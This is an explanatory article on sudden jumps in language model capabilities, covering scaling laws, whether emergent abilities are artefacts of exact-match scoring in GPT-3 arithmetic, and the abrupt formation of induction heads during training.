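# Sudden changes in language model capabilities, and how far small models predict large ones

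## What counts as a genuine transition

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Given the opening "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the right token slightly more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The resulting system can translate, add numbers and answer exam questions, though nobody wrote instructions for any of those tasks.

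As developers build larger language models and train them longer, the models get better at predicting text at a steady and fairly well understood rate. Scores on particular tasks improve less regularly, and some stay at chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about whether such a jump (a sharp rise in a measured score, whatever its cause) reflects a change in what the network computes, and about how far anyone could have predicted it from smaller models. They disagree partly because they use "sudden" to mean several different things.

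### Loss and scaling laws

The standard measure of prediction is cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln q, which is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 4.6 when q is 0.01. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. Loss is a continuous metric, because a slightly better probability gives a slightly lower loss. Exact match, a common way of scoring answers, is not continuous, because it counts an answer as right only if every token is right.

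A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training. Its practical use, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) puts it, is to estimate the loss of a costly model by training cheaper ones. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

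L(p, d) = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

L is the loss at the end of training, p the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to finished training runs. The floor, e, is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term a/p^i is the penalty for having a finite network, where a sets its overall size and i sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows. The term b/d^k is the penalty for a finite amount of training, and b and k play the same roles in it.

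In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of the original figures, and found that the first team's fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants are e = 1.817, a = 482, i = 0.348, b = 2,085 and k = 0.366. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356, or 2.53. Ten times as many of both gives 2.13, and another tenfold increase gives 1.96. Across these three sizes, the geometric mean of the probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 8 to 12 to 14 percent. This series has no step, and the formula could not produce one, because both penalties shrink steadily.

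The formula is only one way to describe the results. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) presents it alongside an earlier formula from Kaplan and colleagues, which combines the same two penalties differently. The constants are also specific to one body of training text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) uses a version in which the floor for a given test text depends on what the model was trained on.

A smooth average can have abrupt parts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens in a fixed test text while a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a given token tended to sit on a plateau, drop over a short stretch and settle on a lower plateau. They described each drop with an S-shaped curve:

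loss(x) ≈ l + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(x − τ))]

Here x is the training step, l the lower plateau, Δ the depth of the drop, τ its midpoint and λ its sharpness; σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Many tokens drop early and progressively fewer drop later, and the sum of these drops is close to the smooth power law seen in the total loss. The paper acknowledges that the S-curve is a convenience, and fitting one to every token assumes that each has a single main drop. Still, the result shows that a smooth total loss does not rule out abrupt changes in the loss on individual tokens.

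### The definition of an emergent ability

Most of the later literature takes its definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition is weaker than often assumed, since a gradual improvement would also meet it. Wei and colleagues add sharpness when they describe the curves, in which performance stays close to random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes the word "suddenly" in the definition itself. Wei and colleagues also treat emergent abilities as unpredictable, inferring that nobody could have foreseen them by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

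(The word has a looser use as well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists studies that call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it explicitly, which involves no claim about size.)

Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an example of a steep rise that followed a wrong guess about what was needed. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers, who knew the model best, suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different kind of model as the remedy. Google's PaLM then scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign.

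Suddenness and unpredictability need not occur together. In *Emergence*, a physicist's survey of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) lists discontinuity among the objective characteristics of a system and unpredictability among those that concern the investigator. Water, for example, boils abruptly but at a predictable temperature. The token-level drops that Wang and colleagues measured were also predictable. In three runs with different random starts, the same token's loss fell at about the same point in training, so observing one run gives a good idea of when to expect the drop in the next.

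Sometimes the underlying quantity changes gradually and the forecast still fails. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, Wei and colleagues examined the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual scores. The loss was already improving in small models whose scores were close to random, but the researchers could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

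Whether a transition is unpredictable depends on which measurement the forecaster extrapolates. When small models score at chance on a task, their scores give almost no information about the scale at which models will begin to beat chance. Another measurement of the same small models might be more informative.

### Three axes

A jump is a steep stretch on a graph whose horizontal axis can be any of several variables. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) writes loss as a function of the tokens seen so far, the number of parameters and the random seed, which fixes a run's starting weights and data order. These variables, together with the make-up of the training data, are enough to describe the disputed cases. The score is then a function S(t, p, m, s) of training time t, parameters p, data mixture m and seed s. A jump over training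 time is a steep stretch in t with p, m and s held fixed, and mathematically it implies nothing about the slope in p or m.

The three kinds of graph also show different things. A graph over training time follows one network as it changes. A graph over model size compares different networks after training, and a graph over data mixture compares trained networks of one size that saw different proportions of some kind of text. Induction heads, which are attention circuits that copy earlier patterns, illustrate the difference. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that they form abruptly during training in every model of two layers or more that one study examined, and that the finished models reach about the same level of the associated skill. The skill therefore jumps when plotted against training time but stays about the same when plotted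 against model size from two layers upward.

Even training time and data budget are different variables, so a snapshot from the middle of a long run is a poor substitute for a model trained on less data. Developers shrink the size of each parameter adjustment over the planned course of a run. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a run measured partway therefore has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point.

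Published graphs often mix different measures of scale. Wei and colleagues plotted scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They note that in most model families compute and parameters grew roughly together while the amount of data stayed fixed. When compute and parameters don't grow together, the apparent threshold changes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they place the rise at 280 billion parameters for Gopher and at 70 billion for Chinchilla, which used similar compute but more data. Data quality also seems to affect the threshold. PaLM at 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, though PaLM's architecture also differed and nobody has separated the causes.

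The survey contains less evidence on data mixture itself. It cites linguistic work in which a model learned a syntactic rule once examples passed a threshold frequency, with parameters and compute held constant. Question-answering in Persian required both PaLM's training data and a size of 62 billion parameters, so the threshold for one factor can depend on another.

A pattern can still recur on several axes. Wang and colleagues found their staggered drops over training steps, data budget and model size. Such a claim requires evidence from separate sweeps, which they ran, with 50 runs for data and 60 for size.

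### What "phase transition" means in physics

Many authors call these jumps phase transitions. In physics the term has a stricter meaning, which McKenzie explains. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, a property like density jumps from one value to another as the temperature crosses a point. In a continuous transition, a quantity called the order parameter is zero on one side of a critical temperature and grows from zero without a jump on the other. Other quantities, such as the heat capacity, may become infinite at that temperature. The usual example is a magnet losing its magnetisation as it warms.

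Strictly, the mathematical breaks that define phase transitions exist only in infinite systems. In the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours, every thermal property is a smooth function of temperature as long as the number of magnets is finite. As a simplified example, suppose N magnets are locked together so that they all point the same way, at temperature T (in suitable units) in an external field h. Their average direction is tanh(Nh/T), which runs from −1 to +1 as the field changes sign. For ten magnets this is a gentle S-curve. The slope at the middle is N/T, so the curve steepens as N grows and becomes a vertical step only when N is infinite, though for the 10²³ or so magnets in a lump of iron no instrument could detect the difference.

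Neural networks are finite, so they cannot have a transition in the strict sense. Whether a jump counts is a matter of degree, and depends on how narrow it is compared with the range over which people measured. A physicist would also want to see the jump sharpen as the system grows. That test is hard to set up for language models, because "size" could mean parameters, data or length of training, and researchers have not agreed on a quantity to serve as order parameter. McKenzie says they are struggling to find agreed metrics with clear discontinuities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) defends the term but accepts that an S-shaped score curve is not enough, and looks for discontinuities in continuous, internal measurements.

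Wei and colleagues use "phase transition" to mean a dramatic change in behaviour that no one would have foreseen from smaller systems. The physics definition doesn't require the change to be unforeseen.

A discontinuity does not by itself prove a difference in kind. Liquid water and steam differ sharply in density at the boiling point, but at high enough pressure water can change from liquid to gas without any discontinuity. McKenzie concludes from this that the difference between them is only quantitative. For networks, the corresponding difference in kind would be an algorithmic transition, an abrupt change in the procedure a network uses for a task. Such a change would be visible under continuous metrics too.

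### The four questions

Distinguishing an algorithmic transition from other kinds of jump requires four kinds of evidence. Each case below ends by briefly addressing each kind.

A genuine jump should still appear when performance is measured with a continuous metric and at closely spaced model sizes. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden, as discussed in a later section. Wide gaps between model sizes can do the same. The PaLM models on either side of the Word in Context rise had 62 and 540 billion parameters, a gap of almost nine times, and two points can't show whether the rise between them was sudden or gradual. The continuous metric also has to be specific to the task, because loss averaged over all text can hide real transitions as well as false ones.

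One test of a genuine transition is whether a known mechanism appears at the same time. The usual candidate is a circuit, a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers often look for one with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal activity. As Kendiukhov explains, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Matching timing also doesn't prove that a circuit produces the new capability, because many things change during training, and two of them can change together by coincidence or through a common cause.

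To show that the mechanism caused the jump, researchers have to interfere with training, by making the circuit easier or harder to form, and check whether the jump comes earlier, later or not at all. Activation patching and ablation show only what a network depends on at the moment of testing. In activation patching, researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activity of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrite that component's activity with the stored activity. If the answer flips from Rome to Paris, the component has a causal role in recalling the fact. In ablation, they disable the component and see whether the skill fails. Changing training is weaker evidence about a mechanism if the mechanism hasn't been identified. For example, Wang and colleagues sped up the fall in loss by 11 percent by changing which texts the model saw and when,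 without needing to know what the network was computing.

One test is whether the jump recurs when training is repeated with different random seeds. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth could alter the outcome as much as redrawing every weight at random. A single run is therefore only one sample of the possible outcomes. If the jump occurs at the same point in every run, its position probably comes from the data and the architecture. If its position varies between runs, a threshold estimated from a single series of models may be partly luck, as the section on adding longer numbers illustrates. Averaging the runs does not solve this, because when half of them jump and half never do, the mean curve settles at an intermediate score that no network had.

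## Multi-digit arithmetic: a jump that mostly depends on the metric

The first emergent abilities that researchers reported came from GPT-3, and some of the most prominent were in arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, tested eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on ten kinds of arithmetic problem. Nobody had trained the models for these tasks. In the main test, each prompt held 50 solved examples followed by a new problem, such as "What is 48 plus 76?". There were 2,000 problems of each kind, and only an exactly correct answer counted.

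The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10 percent of everything else. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 100 percent on two-digit addition, 80 percent on three-digit, about 25 percent on four-digit and 9 to 10 percent on five-digit. On two-digit multiplication, the eight models scored 1.4, 2.9, 2.7, 2.9, 4.3, 6.1, 7.1 and 29.2 percent, from smallest to largest, so extrapolating from the first seven would have given far too low an estimate for the eighth.

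The largest model had probably not memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched its training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found 17 of them. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

### How exact match makes a steep curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that jumps like these can come from the scoring. Their model of the effect is short. (The letters p and L stood for other things in the scaling law above. Here p is the probability that a model gets one token of the answer right, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and N is the number of parameters.)

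Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of model size, (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. This formula has no floor, which suits arithmetic, because the question fully determines the answer. Loss is −ln p, so

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that all L are right is

exact match ≈ p^L

The slope of p^L with respect to p is L·p^(L−1). For a five-token answer, the slope is about 0.3 when p is 0.5 and about 4 when p is 0.95, so the same small gain in p raises the better model's score about 13 times as much as the weaker model's. The table shows the calculation for L = 5.

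| Chance that a token is right (p) | Loss per token | Exact match | Average wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss shrinks by a factor of three to five from each row to the next. Under a power law, equal ratios of loss correspond to equal ratios of model size, so the rows are roughly evenly spaced on the usual logarithmic axis for model size. Exact match stays near zero in the first two rows, then rises by 30 and 44 points over the next two. But the average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), has already fallen by almost half by the second row.

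The size of the test makes the flat part look even flatter. With 2,000 questions the smallest score above zero is 0.05 percent, and a model with a true success rate of 0.001 percent would almost certainly score nothing. Someone would have to ask it about half a million questions to see five right answers. (A later section describes how repeated sampling can measure such small rates.)

L counts tokens, and a token can hold several digits. *Tokenization counts* (2024), a study of arithmetic in OpenAI's later models, used numbers of seven to nine digits so that each number would be three tokens long. An eight-digit answer in that format has an exponent of 3, so the metric should bend its curve less than the digit count suggests.

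### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two solved examples in each prompt. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from exact match to token edit distance. This is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Under the new scoring, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping.

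They also generated more test problems to check whether the small models really scored zero. Every model scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match. As the target string got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance increased roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

This is good evidence that the small models had some of the skill, but weaker evidence that the skill grew smoothly, because OpenAI offered outsiders only four model sizes at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and most of the rise that Brown and colleagues reported occurs between those two sizes.

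### What the 92 percent counts

Outsiders could not query the other model families with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if a jump is a property of the model and the task, it should appear under every reasonable metric. To find possible jumps, they used an existing emergence score, which divides the total rise in a curve by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). A curve that runs 0.25, 0.25, 0.26, 0.26, 0.70 scores about 64, while one that climbs from 0.25 to 0.70 in four equal steps scores 4. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed any possible jumps.

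A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so they also used a list that Jason Wei, first author of the paper that defined emergent abilities, had annotated by hand. Each entry combines one task, one metric and one model family. Only 4 of the 39 metrics appear in the list, and more than 92 percent of the entries use either exact match or multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

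The 92 percent is therefore a share of annotated combinations, not of tasks or of jumps that disappeared when someone changed the metric. The other 8 percent of entries used the two other metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues do not report rescoring them, so the paper does not show that their jumps persist under every metric. Metrics outside the main pair can be sharp too. BLEU, which compares sequences of up to four words with a reference text, can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it contains no four-word sequence.

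The 92 percent figure also needs a base rate. If exact match and multiple choice grade had produced 92 percent of all the curves on the benchmark, we would expect them to produce 92 percent of the jumps even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics. Their stronger evidence comes from LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a two-way question, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the Brier score improves only from 0.30 to 0.20, while the multiple choice grade flips from 0 to 1.

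Some of the reported jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. The paper estimates around a million combinations, though multiplying these figures gives nearer 90,000. Either way, with that many curves, a few will look abrupt by accident.

### Jumps made to order

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in image networks, so they set out to create some. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, at a range of sizes. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as size increased. They then defined a new score, the fraction of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, and for some cutoffs this score rose sharply at a particular size. Similarly, in networks that classify handwritten characters, accuracy on single characters rose steadily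 with size, but a score that required every character in a set to be right showed an apparent jump.

These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump even when the underlying error changes smoothly. They can't show that this happened in any particular language model. The handwriting version is mostly a demonstration of p^L.

Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between versions of the paper. In the May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the conference version, they say it is possibly responsible for some of the claimed abilities, and add that others might genuinely appear abruptly. Schaeffer was less guarded in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where he said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The experiments support only the weaker claim in the conference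 version.

### Whether accuracy per token rises smoothly

The derivation assumes that p rises smoothly. Scaling laws make this plausible only for text on average, and answers to sums are a tiny part of that text.

The original GPT-3 results allow a rough check on two-digit addition, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore. The sum of two two-digit numbers has at most three digits, so the cube root of each exact-match score estimates the accuracy per digit. This is the largest correction for the p^L effect that the number of digits allows.

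| Parameters | Exact match, two-digit addition | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.27 |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.34 |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.33 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.36 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.45 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 0.82 |
| 175 billion | 100% | 1.00 |

The curve is gentler than before, but it still has a step. Going from 2.7 to 6.7 billion parameters adds 0.04 to the estimate, and the next doubling adds 0.33. With one solved example in the prompt instead of 50, the same doubling raises the estimate from 0.58 to 0.90. So for this task, p^L explains part of the jump but leaves much of it unexplained.

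The rest of the jump could still come from scoring. If a model always outputs its most probable token, a digit turns from wrong to right when the correct digit becomes more probable than any other, even if the probabilities are changing slowly. Per-digit accuracy and edit distance therefore have a threshold too. Schaeffer and colleagues also had their models pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which removes this threshold, but they had no 13-billion-parameter model to test.

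The clearest evidence would be the probability that models of every size assign to the correct answer. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured this in the GPT-3 family for a single question, "What is 6 times 4?", and found that the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size. That favours the metric explanation, but one easy multiplication question can't show whether the same was true of two-digit addition.

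### Whether errors are independent

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false and that they use it as an approximation. It fails in addition because one missed carry can make several digits wrong. For example, the sum of 2,748 and 1,256 is 4,004, but someone who forgets the carry from the units column writes 3,994, which has three wrong digits.

How much it matters whether errors are independent depends on the per-token accuracy, p. For a five-token answer with p = 0.8, independent errors give an exact match of 33 percent. If errors always came together, so that an answer was either perfect or entirely wrong, exact match would be 80 percent. If every answer had exactly one wrong token, it would be zero. At p = 0.95, the possible range narrows to between 75 and 95 percent. If errors always came together, exact match would equal p, so any jump in the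 score would have to be a jump in p itself.

The simple model also assumes that a digit is equally hard to get right in a short sum and a long one, which GPT-3's results plainly contradict. GPT-3 scored 80 percent on three-digit addition, which implies an accuracy of about 0.93 per digit. At that rate it should have scored about 75 percent on four-digit addition, but it scored about 25. Each digit was harder to get right in the longer sums, and the exponent can't account for that.

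Later work on open models gives some idea why. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about two billion parameters, adds numbers of up to nine digits, and found no single algorithm covering all lengths. By contrast, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examined four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that score 98.5 to 100 percent on simple addition, and found separate internal pathways for different digit positions, even in models whose tokens contain several digits. Separate pathways make it more reasonable to treat the digits as partly independent. Both studies looked at finished models, so neither shows how the method changes as models grow.

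### When only the whole answer is useful

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under another metric, but denies that this makes all emergent abilities a mirage. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows continuously with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near one over a short period of training.

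Many real tasks, such as a long chain of reasoning, succeed only if every step is right. If a task has 50 independent steps, a system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 0.5 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step it completes the task 36 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent per step, 95 percent of the time. Over that range, users see the system go from almost never completing the task to completing it nearly every time.

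Barak also argues that someone who knows the steps of a task can measure the success rate on each step in small models and multiply the rates to predict success on the whole task. For many tasks, nobody knows how to break the work into steps before a system has solved it, so an accurate forecast of the loss may not be enough to predict which tasks a model with ten times the compute will solve. Long tasks also magnify small forecasting errors. In the 50-step example, if the true success rate per step is 99 percent, the model completes the whole task 61 percent of the time, but a forecast of 98 percent per step would put that figure at 36 percent.

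Barak's argument is consistent with the account of how exact match bends a curve, and he relies on the same formula. But he rejects the inference that a jump produced by the formula is unimportant. He seems right about that, since whoever asked for the sum wanted the correct total. Edit distance also isn't a good measure of being nearly right. If the correct total is 4,004, the answer 3,994 is off by 10 and has three wrong digits, while 9,004 is off by 5,000 and has one.

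### Why a smooth score can hide a change of method

Edit distance and the Brier score measure outputs, and the same outputs can come from abilities that developed very differently inside the network. If models learned each of five digit positions by a separate rule, and each rule appeared abruptly at a different model size, the average number of wrong digits would fall from five to zero in small steps spread across the range of sizes. Each step would be an algorithmic transition, but a graph with only a few model sizes would seem to show steady improvement. The conference version of the mirage paper discusses a similar hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues, in which language consists of many discrete subtasks and larger networks learn more of them, and calls it worth further study.

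In the "6 times 4" experiment, the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly, but the wrong answers changed in kind. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question, somewhat larger ones favoured multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest favoured 24. Henighan and colleagues describe these as phases of learning. When asked for the first and the second president of the United States, mid-sized models gave most of the probability to George Washington both times, and only larger ones distinguished the two questions. Models of different sizes seem to have handled the same question in different ways even though the score improved gradually, but nobody examined the networks' internals to check.

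A continuous metric can also jump when the underlying change is gradual. Barak cites his own work with colleagues on parity, the task of deciding whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. During training, both the error and the loss dropped abruptly, while the network's weights on the relevant bits had been growing more gradually. A later section describes addition experiments in which models of the same size split into failures and successes even when researchers score them by loss.

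### The four questions for arithmetic

Most of the jump disappears under edit distance, a continuous metric, but the rescored models were few and far apart in size. Even under this metric, two-digit addition improves steeply between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and only measuring the models' probabilities could explain why.

*Mechanism.* Outsiders could query GPT-3 but not look inside it, so there is no known circuit whose appearance could be matched to the rise.

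Rescoring changes the measurement without changing the training, so it can show that a metric produced a jump but not what made the models better at adding.

The published curves include only one model at each size. A second 13-billion-parameter model, trained from a different random seed, might have scored well above or below 55 percent.

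## Induction heads and syntax heads: attention circuits that form abruptly

Researchers who train their own networks can save copies throughout training and search each copy for circuits, which outsiders could not do with GPT-3. They have found two kinds of attention circuit that form within a short stretch of training: the induction heads mentioned earlier, and syntax heads, which connect grammatically related words.

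### How attention works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. The network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text, and every layer adds to it. A layer usually has an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel.

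A head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's vector. If one earlier token's key matches the query far better than the rest, the head in effect copies information from that token, and researchers say that the head attends to it. Training determines how each head computes its queries, keys and values, so nobody chooses in advance what each head does.

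### The induction circuit

An induction head completes a pattern that has already occurred once. If a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the head makes [B] more probable as the next token. As a simplified example, suppose the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "Durs" and "ley" and has occurred once. When the model reads "Durs" again, the head makes "ley" more probable. The circuit needs two heads in different layers.

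1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. It adds to the vector for "ley" the information that "Durs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, the second "Durs". Its keys describe the token before each position, so the query matches the key at "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" from that position to the output, which raises its probability.

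The procedure depends only on repetition, so it works even for tokens that never occurred together in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore test for it by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice. They count a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes that token more probable.

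### The jump during training

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much each model benefits from having more text to go on:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is negative when the extra text helps, and the paper usually gives its size without the sign. Its size was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. They never formed in one-layer models, and the score never rose much in those models.

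The change was large enough to show in the total loss. Loss normally falls more slowly as training goes on, but in this window it fell faster for a while, leaving a bump in the curve. An abrupt change in a single skill may not show in the total loss, so a visible bump suggests that this change affected a lot of text.

Predictions of individual tokens show more clearly what changed. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would make this mistake, so the example is stronger evidence of induction heads than a general improvement would be.

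### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Olsson and colleagues consider another explanation for why induction heads form just as in-context learning improves. The network may be learning at that point to combine heads in different layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. Those other mechanisms might account for much of the improvement.

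To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)

Training sets the value of s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump that they otherwise lack, and deeper models showed it earlier. The result ties the jump to information about the previous token, but it doesn't completely single out induction heads, since the blended keys would help any other mechanism that uses the same information.

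The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which the researchers disabled a head and measured the score again. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also have MLPs, the ablations show that induction heads contribute, but Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence that these heads contribute most of the in-context learning only suggestive, because attention and MLP layers can interact.

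They did no ablations on the full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational. It's also coarser, since they sometimes had only 15 saved copies from a large model's whole training run. They also give examples of what induction heads in large models can do. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copies random sequences, which makes it an induction head by their definition. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it also attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying in large models, but not that they account for most in-context learning there.

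*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports how well small open models completed a repeated sequence after their strongest induction head was ablated. The effect was significant in three models and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage, or more.

The weak results are hard to interpret because a network can have spare induction heads, so disabling one head at a time can make an important mechanism look unimportant. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with eight heads in its second layer. The strongest head could solve about 98 percent of the problems with the other seven switched off. But removing only that head also left accuracy at about 98 percent, because the weaker heads together made up for it.

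### Learning a task from examples

The score in these experiments measures how much earlier text helps a model predict later text. "In-context learning" can also mean, more narrowly, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did with sums. It is much less certain that induction heads are responsible for this few-shot learning.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats induction heads as a distinct mechanism from function vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples share, but finds that the two are correlated. Its main finding, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider summarise it in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), is that few-shot learning depends on the function vector heads.

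*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested the link by leaving out of the training loss any token that an induction circuit could have predicted, so the network gained much less from copying. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads, and training showed none of the usual abrupt changes. They could still learn tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt; giving the opposite of a word after seeing other pairs of opposites is a task of this kind. Some copying remained, so weak induction heads may still have helped. But this kind of few-shot learning evidently doesn't need an abrupt change, which counts against the broader version of Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis.

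### Why the circuit forms abruptly

Training changes each parameter in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss, and half an induction circuit reduces the loss very little. Information about previous tokens is of little use until another head matches it to the current token and something copies the result to the output.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has to learn a product of three vectors. The effect is the same with three single numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1:

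loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Training then changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If a starts at 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. When all three learn together from 0.1, their product stays below one eighth for the first 8.1 units of time and then climbs to 0.73 in the next 1.4. With b and c fixed at 1, the product goes from 0.1 to 0.73 in 1.2 units, with no plateau. The formula resembles the p^L that bends exact-match scores in arithmetic, except that the multiplication here slows the learning itself, while in arithmetic it affected only the score.

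Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on short puzzles to find out which parts of a real induction circuit correspond to a, b and c. Each puzzle showed two handwritten characters with random labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to predict that character's label. For a long time the network guessed between the two labels, then its accuracy rose abruptly from 50 to 99.99 percent.

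They repeated the training with parts of the computation clamped so that those parts worked correctly from the start. When they clamped the whole first layer, the jump lasted about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they clamped everything except copying the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. They concluded that the jump comes from three interacting parts: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output.

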